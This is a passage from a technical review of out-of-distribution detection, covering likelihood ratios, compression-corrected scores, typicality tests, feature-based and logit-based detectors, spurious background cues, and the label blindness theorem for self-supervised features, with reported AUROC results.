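Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) encountered the problem with DNA sequences in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Software that identifies bacteria from DNA often receives sequences from bacteria outside its training data. Ren and colleagues trained a network to predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it. They then used the likelihood it assigned to sequences to detect classes of bacteria discovered later, with an AUROC of only 63%.

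The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related groups tend to have similar values. An unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it lacked the patterns typical of the training classes.

Ren and colleagues suppose that an input consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). They train a second model, p₀, on corrupted copies of the training data and compare the two:

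likelihood-ratio score = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

Ren and colleagues score a sequence by the ratio of its likelihoods under two models, one trained on the original data and a background model trained on corrupted copies. If both models describe the background, such as GC-content, equally well, its contribution cancels and only the semantic part remains. To make the corrupted copies, they replace each letter with a different one with a fixed probability, usually 10% to 20%. At 10%, a sequence with 70% GC-content still has about 67%, but a particular ten-letter pattern survives only 35% of the time. The background model can therefore learn the overall composition much better than the patterns. On the DNA benchmark, the ratio outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

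The same reasoning is weaker for images. Random replacement affects the pixels of an object and its surroundings equally. Replacing 15% of a truck's pixels disrupts local smoothness much more than it obscures the truck, which is still recognisable. The cancellation may therefore leave fine texture rather than the object.

Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on two image pairs, FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Serrà and colleagues list its AUROC as 99.7% on the first pair and 91% on the second. The datasets within each pair differ greatly in complexity, so neither result shows that the score responds to content. The method also needs a suitable noise rate, which Ren and colleagues chose using other unfamiliar data, such as grey-scale CIFAR-10 images.

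In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) reran the ratio on Glow with the noise rate fixed at 20%. The AUROC rose from 8% to 85% with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, but fell from 99% to 11% with the datasets swapped. The content differs by the same amount in both directions, so this version of the score can't be responding mainly to content.

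### Subtracting compressed size

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor in place of the background model:

complexity-corrected score = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

Here d is the number of colour values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per colour value. A compressor that produces short files for some images behaves like a model that assigns those images high probability, so the score is also a likelihood ratio. It is high when the trained model has little or no advantage over the general-purpose compressor, as might happen for images unlike the model's training data.

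In the following example, the bits for the house number and the familiar photograph are Glow's rounded averages for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The other figures are invented.

| Image | Bits per colour value under the model | Bits per colour value after compression | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 2.4 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| Photograph of a familiar class | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2.0 |
| Photograph of a new class | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2.0 |

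Likelihood alone makes the familiar photograph (3.5) look more unusual than the house number (2.4). Subtracting the compressed size reverses the ranking, because the model needs 2.0 fewer bits than the compressor for the photograph but only 1.1 fewer for the house number. The photograph of a new class still gets the same score as the familiar one. The score would separate them only if the model needed more bits for a new object than for a familiar object of equal compressed size.

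The published results follow this pattern fairly closely. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 8% to 95% on SVHN and from 58% to 74% on CIFAR-100. For PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, trained on the same data, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 53% to 54%.

Much of Glow's apparent gain may reflect whether an image was in the training set rather than what the image shows. Serrà and colleagues obtained Glow's AUROC of 74% by comparing unfamiliar images with the images Glow had trained on. By the same measure, CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 62%, although they show the same ten classes as the training images.

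The results also depend on the compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits was 49% with JPEG2000 (about chance), 84% with PNG and 99.7% with FLIF. The digits and the trained model were the same each time, so the differences came from the compressor alone.

### A background of natural images

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) first tested how much Glow's likelihood depends on the objects in an image. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The combined image looks much more like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihoods of images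 sharing its amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of images sharing its phases.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also found that Glow models trained on different collections of photographs ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order. To remove what the models have in common, they trained one Glow on the familiar collection and another on the broad collection 80 Million Tiny Images, and used the ratio of the two likelihoods as the score. An image counts as unusual if it is likely under the general model but not under the specific one.

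| AUROC with Glow | SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 new | CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN new | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 new | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 98% | 9% | 52% | 49% |
| PNG size subtracted | 74% | 75% | 57% | 44% |
| Ratio to Glow trained on Tiny Images | 100% | 94% | 67% | 53% |

The two CIFAR columns are the most informative results available for these corrections. Averaged over both directions, the AUROC is 50% for the likelihood alone, 51% after subtracting PNG size, and 60% for the ratio to the general natural-image model. Subtracting PNG size therefore cancels a bias without making the score measurably more sensitive to the objects. The ratio does add some sensitivity, but far less than its 94% on SVHN would suggest.

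If both models were perfect, the ratio of their densities would be the best possible score for telling the familiar collection from images in general. The weak result on CIFAR-100 therefore suggests that the two models differ little in what they have learned about objects.

The background model must also have the same design as the main one. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired Glow with a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 was only 17%. PixelCNN++ described the CIFAR datasets much better than Glow did, but its advantage on SVHN was smaller, so the ratio replaced the old bias with a new one.

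Their other proposal is to score images by the likelihood of Glow's last stage alone, which needs no second model. Glow produces its list z in three stages, and the last carries more of the overall shape. When Schirrmeister and colleagues exchanged the last-stage numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image and ran Glow backwards, the class visible in each picture changed with them. Last-stage likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.26 between models trained on different collections, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. They report that the last stage works remarkably well as a detector, while the first two stages gave AUROCs of 7% and 14% on SVHN. These results are better evidence of a response to content than a successful subtraction is, because the score uses the part of the model that determines the object.

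### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags batches with unusually high or low average likelihoods. They set the threshold so that 99% of batches drawn from held-out familiar images would pass. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, but only 1% of familiar batches.

The test did much worse on CIFAR-100, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues consider this unsurprising because they regard CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100. That overlap doesn't explain their result with Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Glow gave CIFAR photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the portraits. The CIFAR likelihoods were even slightly closer to the training average than those of held-out portraits,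 so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images while accepting the portraits.

The likelihood can also discard information that a different test can use. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged about 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a collection of letters, even with 25 images per batch. Another test, which uses the model's gradients to compare the images themselves, flagged every ten-image batch.

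Testing images in batches also makes the task easier, and Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in groups that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. Serrà and colleagues tried a version of the typicality test for single images with Glow, which reached 85% on SVHN but 58% on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary likelihood also scored 58%. The typicality test changes which likelihoods count as suspicious, but it uses no information about an image beyond its likelihood.

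Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce an input to one or a few numbers. They instead keep a list of likelihoods for different parts of the input. This improved detection of unfamiliar batches of tabular data and MNIST images, but the experiments don't show whether a longer list would help with new objects in photographs.

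*The Signal in the Noise* describes another score, which penalises images whose likelihood varies between separately trained models. Serrà and colleagues list its published AUROC on SVHN as 100%, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance.

### Changing the flow

If a flow gains likelihood by predicting pixels from their neighbours, a different design might force it to learn more about objects. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside the flow and also changed which pixels each layer can use. They divided the image into quarters and let each layer predict one quarter from the previous quarter. Information about a quarter then has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter again.

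With this design, a flow trained on clothes gave clothes a higher average likelihood than digits. A flow trained on CelebA still gave portraits a lower likelihood than house numbers, but only slightly. When the design used the top and bottom halves of the image instead, both flows gave the unfamiliar images a higher average likelihood.

Schirrmeister and colleagues made a larger change by replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which favour local patterns, with layers that connect every pixel to every other. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 15% to 81%. The new model fit FashionMNIST much less well, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, so a model that fits the pixels better can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution images.

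These experiments show that a flow's design affects which low-level patterns dominate the likelihood. But digits and house numbers are simpler than the training images, so showing that a redesigned flow responds to objects would require comparing equally complex images.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) uses the flow's sensitivity to pixel patterns instead of trying to remove it. The goal is to detect changes such as sensor noise or altered lighting in images whose content stays the same. A camera operator looking for faults needs a detector that responds to appearance in this way. The flow models the fine detail of an image given a blurred version of it, and the score combines likelihood with typicality.

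### Density over learned features

A flow can also model the features g(x) that an encoder network computes from an image x, instead of the pixels. The score is then −log p(g(x)). Two images with the same features get the same score, however different they look and however good the flow is. Fog that changes the features can change the score even when the object stays the same. The encoder therefore limits which changes the flow can detect, and it needs tests of its own.

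Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from an ImageNet classifier and tested them on six pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. The AUROC was at least 99% for every pairing except CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it was 73%. These experiments don't include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

The flow can also lose information that the features contain. Kim and Yoon used features from another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-152, and scored each image by its similarity to the closest training image, without a flow. This gave an AUROC of 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The encoders differ, so the comparison with 73% isn't exact, but it suggests that the flow was at least partly responsible for the weaker result.

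#### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon use this similarity in a repair called Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). It adds random noise to an image before the flow computes its likelihood:

SPEM score = −log p(x + ε), where ε has standard deviation α(1 − λ)

Here λ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of the closest training image, and α sets the overall strength of the noise. If α is 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. This fourfold increase raises the entropy of the noise by two bits per colour value. The added noise makes unfamiliar images more complex, so they lose the advantage of being simple.

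Kim and Yoon support this with a lower bound on how far the average log-likelihood of familiar images exceeds that of unfamiliar images after noise. For the simpler case in which only the unfamiliar images receive noise, with standard deviation σ, the bound is:

(d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ P_θ)

P and Q are the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, H is entropy, and the last term measures how badly the model P_θ fits the familiar images. More noise raises the bound, whatever the images show. In practice, adding noise only to SVHN brought the AUROC close to 100% once σ exceeded about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

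With a flow called ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC for SVHN from 3% to 99.2%. When Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, the AUROC was 99.4%. In this version, the flow measures only how strong the noise is, and the noise depends on the image only through λ. Similarity alone reached 99.5%. It matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten dataset pairs and trailed by 0.03 percentage points on the tenth. Kim and Yoon therefore don't claim that SPEM is better than similarity alone.

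To show that the flow can still contribute, they replaced λ with random values that separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well (76% AUROC). With SVHN as the familiar collection, SPEM then reached between 78% and 82%. But the flow's ordinary likelihood alone exceeds 99% on those same pairs, so combining it with a weak similarity signal made detection worse.

The results also depend on which encoder supplies λ. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, with the same kind of flow, the AUROC was 96% with ResNet-50, 86% with ResNet-101 and 92% with ResNet-152. None of the ten pairs is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so the comparison that would best separate content from complexity is missing for SPEM too.

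Kim and Yoon tested changes in appearance that left the content largely the same, using MNIST digits as the familiar images and altered digits as the unfamiliar ones. SPEM's AUROC was 99.99% for digits in fog and 62% for rotated digits. A digit in fog is still the same digit, so a detector meant to follow content should treat it as familiar. Similarity alone gave almost identical figures, so in this test the response to appearance was already present in the encoder's features.

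## Why can a classifier be confident about an object it never learned?

Suppose a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs receives a photograph of a fox. Because of the fox's long muzzle, the logit is 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The top probability and the energy are then:

top probability = exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(1)) = 99.3%

energy = −log(exp(6) + exp(1)) = −6.01

A real dog might have logits of 5 and 1, which give a top probability of 98.2% and an energy of −5.02. Both scores would rank the fox as more familiar than the dog.

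The 99.3% is the probability of "dog" assuming that the picture shows either a dog or a cat. An expert could be 99% sure that the animal is a fox and split the remaining 1% between dog and cat, with dog 148 times as likely. If the expert learned that it wasn't a fox, they would be 99.3% sure that it was a dog. High confidence in "dog" therefore means only that a dog is much more likely than a cat, which is compatible with near certainty that the animal is neither.

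Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. But the usual training loss doesn't require that level to be higher for familiar objects than for new ones. Adding 3 to both of the fox's logits would leave the probabilities unchanged and lower the energy by 3. Energy can still detect new objects if they happen to produce smaller logits.

### New objects with familiar features

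MSP, the maximum logit, energy and the usual feature distances are all functions of the features z in the last hidden layer. Like a flow trained on learned features, they can't tell apart two images with the same features:

score(x) = h(z(x)) for some function h

if z(x₁) = z(x₂), then score(x₁) = h(z(x₁)) = h(z(x₂)) = score(x₂)

If the features of new objects have exactly the same distribution as those of known objects, every score h computed from those features has an AUROC of 50%, so a better formula for h can't help. A detector that also uses earlier layers can avoid this limit, but only if the images of new and known objects still differ in those layers.

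Classifier training gives some reason to expect an unfamiliar object to share features with a known class. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) points out that a classifier with k classes needs to keep only about log₂ k bits of information about an image. That is one bit for cats and dogs, and about ten for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Details that distinguish a fox from a dog don't help a cat-dog classifier choose a label. However, log₂ k bits is only a minimum, and real networks may keep much more.

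Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs, which were not in the training data. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, and a two-dimensional plot showed the dogs' features almost entirely overlapping with the cats'. Presumably the network had learned features that separate animals from vehicles, and cats and dogs share those features.

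Classifiers can also confuse objects that look less alike than dogs and cats. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-5, on only cars and trucks. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. The dogs apparently had whatever features the network used to tell trucks from cars.

These examples don't show whether the networks discarded the difference or the scores didn't use it, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions. Garrepalli proposed a test to tell these apart. A second classifier, called an oracle, learns to distinguish known from new classes using only the network's features. It trains on labelled examples of the new classes, which an ordinary detector doesn't have. If the oracle succeeds where the detector fails, the features contain the information but the detector's score doesn't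 use it.

### Information that a score doesn't use

Li and colleagues ran an oracle test on four ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand training classes), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pairing of classifier and image set, they trained a linear oracle and tested it on held-out images.

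They then split the Mahalanobis score's error into parts. The gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% is the error from indistinguishable features. To measure the error from irrelevant features, they found the main directions in which the known and unfamiliar features vary, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. The gain over using all directions is the error from irrelevant features. For example, if the AUROC is 78% with all directions and 88% with the best selection, and the oracle reaches 93%, then indistinguishable features account for 7 points of the error, irrelevant features for 10, and other causes for the remaining 5.

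Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections. Selecting directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the ViTs.

Irrelevant features can make a detector much less accurate. Suppose a new object differs from known ones in a single feature, by four standard deviations. A distance based on that feature alone has an AUROC of 99.5%. If we add 511 independent features that carry no information about novelty, their random variation obscures the difference and the AUROC falls to about 64%. The informative feature is still present, but the detector would need a way to identify it among the 512.

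Which feature directions work best depends on what the new images show. With one of the ViTs, the 32 directions that helped the detector find ImageNet-OOD objects made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which try to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, improved detection little or not at all for ViTs. With ResNet-50 features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis formula with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the resulting model described the familiar data less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

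*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings that included documents and text. Balachandran switched off parts of each network, recorded how its features changed, and trained an oracle on these responses. The oracle's AUROC was between 87% and 100%, and no detector without labelled OOD examples matched it. In one setting, a language model had learned to sort newsgroup posts into topics that didn't include Mac hardware. Detectors identified posts about Mac hardware with an AUROC of only 51% to 60%, while the oracle reached 88%.

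A low AUROC can also come from a faulty test. Balachandran first measured 33% for a detector that had to flag office memos as unfamiliar, but the model's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos. After removing the memos and retraining the model, Balachandran measured 91%. The dogs in the ResNet-18 experiment were absent from training, so this fault doesn't explain the 53.7%.

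A linear oracle can miss a difference that a more flexible one would find, so the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may be partly reducible. An oracle can also use any difference between two collections, including how the photographs were taken, so its success proves that the features differ but not that the objects cause the difference.

### Ambiguous images of known classes

A classifier can also be unsure about a familiar image because it shows objects from more than one class. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with more than one correct label. Classifiers were much less certain about these images than about other ImageNet images. When logit-based scores were used to distinguish the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

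Classifiers made the opposite mistake on the "striped" category of Textures. They were as confident about these images as about ImageNet objects, so MSP, the maximum logit and energy all performed close to chance. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar collections, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images (FPR95).

Li and colleagues found high miss rates with text as well. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the same measure, MSP missed 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and 83% from QNLI, which pairs questions with passages from Wikipedia. The SNLI result is weaker evidence that MSP fails to respond to content, because SNLI pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so a detector of new classes should accept them.

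### Ensembles and training on outliers

One common proposal is to measure how much several plausible versions of a classifier disagree. Ensembles do this with separately trained networks, and Bayesian methods do it with a probability distribution over a network's weights. Ideally, the versions agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement between versions of a classifier concerns which known label is right, and that it shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data on cats and dogs, all the versions could agree even when shown a fox. They tested this on a classifier with a Bayesian last layer, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar objects, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary classifier. The experiment varied only the last layer, so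 it doesn't show how quickly the advantage would fade for an ensemble of whole networks.

Outlier exposure instead changes the training, by also teaching the classifier to give every known class the same probability on a collection of other images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection on most collections with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure was nearly perfect on small OOD benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute much of its success to overlap between the outliers used in training and those in the test.

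Adding a "none of these" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class makes the classifier learn what distinguishes cups and skyscrapers from the known classes, but those differences may not distinguish other new objects.

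### Background cues

A classifier can also be confident because of an object's surroundings. If most waterbirds in the training images appear on water, the water helps predict the label. The classifier can then confidently label a boat on a lake "waterbird".

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. They varied the share of birds on the matching background, then used the energy score to detect land and water scenes with neither kind of bird.

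| Training birds on the matching background | Empty scenes missed (FPR95) | AUROC for empty scenes | SVHN house numbers missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 89% | 15% |
| 70% | 74% | 81% | 26% |
| 90% | 74% | 80% | 44% |

The classifier labelled 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the land scenes as landbirds, which is strong evidence that it relied on the background. The trend in missed scenes is less certain because results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, and there were only four runs per setting. The detector missed 60% of the scenes even when the background gave no information about the bird, so correlation between the two can't be the only cause of the misses.

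Feature-based detectors helped much less with empty scenes with shared backgrounds than with unrelated images. When 70% of the birds had matching backgrounds, switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score cut the share of unrelated images missed from 48% to 1%, but the share of empty scenes missed fell only from 75% to 69%.

The cue can be something other than the background, such as a person's gender. Ming and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair colours, using portraits in which 83% of the grey-haired people were men. It labelled 87% of bald men as grey-haired.

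They also prove that a background cue can produce any level of confidence. Consider two equally common classes and a new object whose own features favour neither. The probability of "waterbird" is then:

P(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βb))

Here b measures how strongly the background suggests water, and β is a positive weight the classifier has learned. If β is 1, a background with b = 2.3 gives a probability of 99%, even though nothing about the object suggests a bird. Strengthening the background cue can bring the probability as close to 100% as we like. The theorem shows that such inputs can exist in this simplified model, but not how often they occur in practice.

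One remedy is to train on backgrounds without their objects. *FodFoM* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) blurs the known object in a training image and assigns the result to an extra "outlier" class, so that the classifier no longer gives a known label to the background alone. It also uses artificially generated outliers, and reports better detection than earlier methods. Like outlier exposure, this depends on choosing in advance which cues the classifier should learn to ignore.

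### Detecting the absence of familiar features

Despite these failures, logit-based detectors often work. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that such detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A classifier that recognizes trucks by their wheels, windows and cargo beds has no feature for wings, but it can still give a bird a low truck logit because the bird has no wheels.

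Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded a fixed activation level. On average, images of the known classes had about ten such features, and images of the other four classes had about six. This fits the earlier observation that unfamiliar inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors.

To check that the missing features belonged to the objects, the researchers trained another classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. They blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which features became weaker. These features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum-logit score across 857 images of new objects. In the image with the most unusual score, the maximum logit was about 7.5 below the average for familiar objects, and weaker object features accounted for 6.2 of that difference.

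For the new objects that the detector scored as most familiar, these features raised the logit above its usual level instead. This happens with the fox, whose muzzle and ears activate features the classifier learned from dogs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a new category very similar to a known one produces a confident mistake. Detection by absence can therefore respond to content, but only when the new content lacks something the classifier already uses.

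### Do better classifiers solve the problem?

If detection depends on familiar features, learning more specific ones should help. A classifier that has to separate 100 breeds of dog needs more detailed features than one that separates dogs from cats, and a fox is less likely to match them all. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case for this view, finding that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at detecting new ones.

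In one experiment, a small network was trained on 20 classes from TinyImageNet and tested on 180 others. Longer training, more varied images and other standard improvements raised its accuracy from 64% to 84%. The AUROC of the maximum logit also rose, from 70% to 83%, without any change aimed at detection. Averaging five networks added only one more point.

Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated. But calibration concerns images of known classes, so a cat-dog classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be 99.3% confident about a fox.

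Their other explanation is that feature vectors grow longer during training for easy examples than for difficult ones. A new object will often resemble a difficult example, so its maximum logit will be low. This agrees with the familiarity hypothesis and has the same exception, because a new object can also resemble an easy example and have a high maximum logit.

Larger studies give mixed support. Galil (2023) compared 525 ImageNet classifiers in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* and also found that accuracy and detection of new classes rise together. In the *ICONIC-444* (2026) experiments, reducing the training data lowered both accuracy and detection, most sharply for new images related to the training classes. However, Wang and colleagues found that the relationship was positive on small datasets and negative on large ones.

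In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tried to isolate the effect of training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods.

| Comparison | Correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues: small datasets | 0.95 |
| Vaze and colleagues: varied ImageNet networks, new classes similar to known ones | 0.88 |
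| Vaze and colleagues: varied ImageNet networks, less similar new classes | 0.63 |
| Vaze and colleagues: ImageNet networks of the ResNet family | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Krumpl and colleagues: ResNet-50 up to the standard accuracy of 76% | 0.38 |
| Krumpl and colleagues: ResNet-50 at or above the standard accuracy | −0.08 |

The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Krumpl and colleagues use a rank correlation and pool 21 detectors, whose differences weaken any overall trend. The change of direction is still informative. Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist deliberately misleading inputs but lowers its accuracy somewhat. Methods such as blending training images raised accuracy above the standard level but compressed the networks' features, so known and new images overlapped more. Higher accuracy therefore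 doesn't guarantee better detection, and the effect depends on the training method that raised it and the detector used.

A correlation also doesn't measure how good the best detectors are. For a ResNet-50 with 79% accuracy on ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues report a maximum-logit AUROC of 79% for dissimilar new classes and 73% for similar ones. A better network could score higher and still miss many new objects.

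Large pre-trained models show the biggest gains. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the new data, it reached an AUROC of 96%, up from the previous best of 85%. Adding one labelled image of each new class to the training raised the AUROC to 98.7%. This fits the oracle experiments, since a detector can learn which features matter from a few examples.

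Li and colleagues accept that larger models and more varied pre-training generally help, but they found that many errors remain. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum-logit detection missed 80% of new objects with ResNet-50 and 45% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large model pre-trained on 142 million images. The linear oracle's AUROC for the large model was more than 5 points short of 100%, and the best ordinary detector was well below the oracle. At this scale, missing information therefore explains less of the error than the difficulty of choosing the right features without examples of new objects.

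The results establish that accuracy on known classes can't replace a direct test on new ones. They support Vaze and colleagues' view that a better classifier helps, but not the idea that a good classifier is enough. They also don't establish Li and colleagues' strongest claim, that the approach is fundamentally flawed, because a detector can have a flawed objective and still make few errors in a particular use.

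Such a test must account for pre-training. Vaze and colleagues note that their ViT did unusually well partly because its pre-training had included the supposedly new categories. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly for the best models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. If a cat-dog classifier's pre-training included labelled foxes, flagging a fox as new is weak evidence that it would detect an animal absent from all its training data.

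## Can a detector trained without labels know which changes matter?

A classifier learns from labels which differences between images matter, even if it learns them incompletely. Because labels are expensive, many researchers instead train detectors on a surrogate task that requires only the images. In SimCLR, a widely used method, the network receives two altered copies of each image, for instance cropped or recoloured, and learns to match the copies that came from the same image. Another common task is predicting how far an image has been rotated. Engineers then apply a feature distance, such as the nearest-neighbour score, to the learned features.

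These tasks don't depend on the classes a user cares about. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that under certain conditions the resulting detector can't detect new classes at all, a failure they call label blindness.

### The label blindness theorem

The theorem uses two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The entropy H(a) is the uncertainty about a variable a, and H(a | b) is the uncertainty that remains after we learn b. The mutual information I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b) is how much learning b reduces the uncertainty about a, and it is zero if a and b are independent.

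Suppose that an image x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the correct answer to the surrogate task, y₁, depends only on x₁. The network turns x into features z. The theorem assumes that training finds features that contain everything the surrogate task needs and that minimise

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

The first term measures how much information about the image the features keep. The second rewards information that is useful for the task, with a positive weight β. This is the information-bottleneck assumption, under which a network keeps what its task requires and discards the rest. By the theorem, I(x₂; z) = 0, which means the features contain no information about x₂.

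If the features are enough for the task, they determine y₁, so H(z) = H(y₁) + H(z | y₁). If they are also computed without randomness, I(x; z) = H(z). The second term of the loss is the same for all features that are enough for the task, so the loss is lowest when H(z | y₁) is zero. The features then contain only y₁, which is independent of x₂, so they carry no information about x₂.

Suppose the labels the user cares about, y₂, depend only on x₂. Restricting the training set to certain labels doesn't change the distribution of x₁, so the features still contain no information about y₂. New and known classes therefore have the same feature distribution, so every score computed from the features has an AUROC of 50%.

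For example, suppose each training photograph shows one of four animals against one of four backgrounds, with all 16 combinations equally common. The animal and the background each carry two bits of information. The surrogate task requires only the background, the labels are the animals, and β is 2.

| What the features record | Information kept, I(x; z) | Useful for the task, I(z; y₁) | Loss | Could reveal a new animal? |
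|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | No |
| Animal only | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 | Yes |
| Background only | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 | No |
| Both | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0 | Yes |

Training therefore favours features that record only the background. A fox on a familiar background gets the same features as a cat on the same background, so no score based on these features can flag the fox. A cat on an unfamiliar background might raise an alarm.

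Real features are rarely exactly independent of the labels. For these cases, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality:

H_b(e) + P(e) log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

Here P(e) is the probability of guessing a label y wrongly from the features, |Y| is the number of possible labels, and H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P(e). If y only says whether an image is ID or OOD, and both are equally common, the inequality becomes H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(z; y). With no information about y, the error rate is 50%. With 0.1 bits, it is at least 32%. Yang, Yu and Desell call this situation approximate label blindness. The inequality gives the minimum error for a given amount of information, but it can't be used to predict how much information a trained network will keep.

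### The Adjacent OOD test

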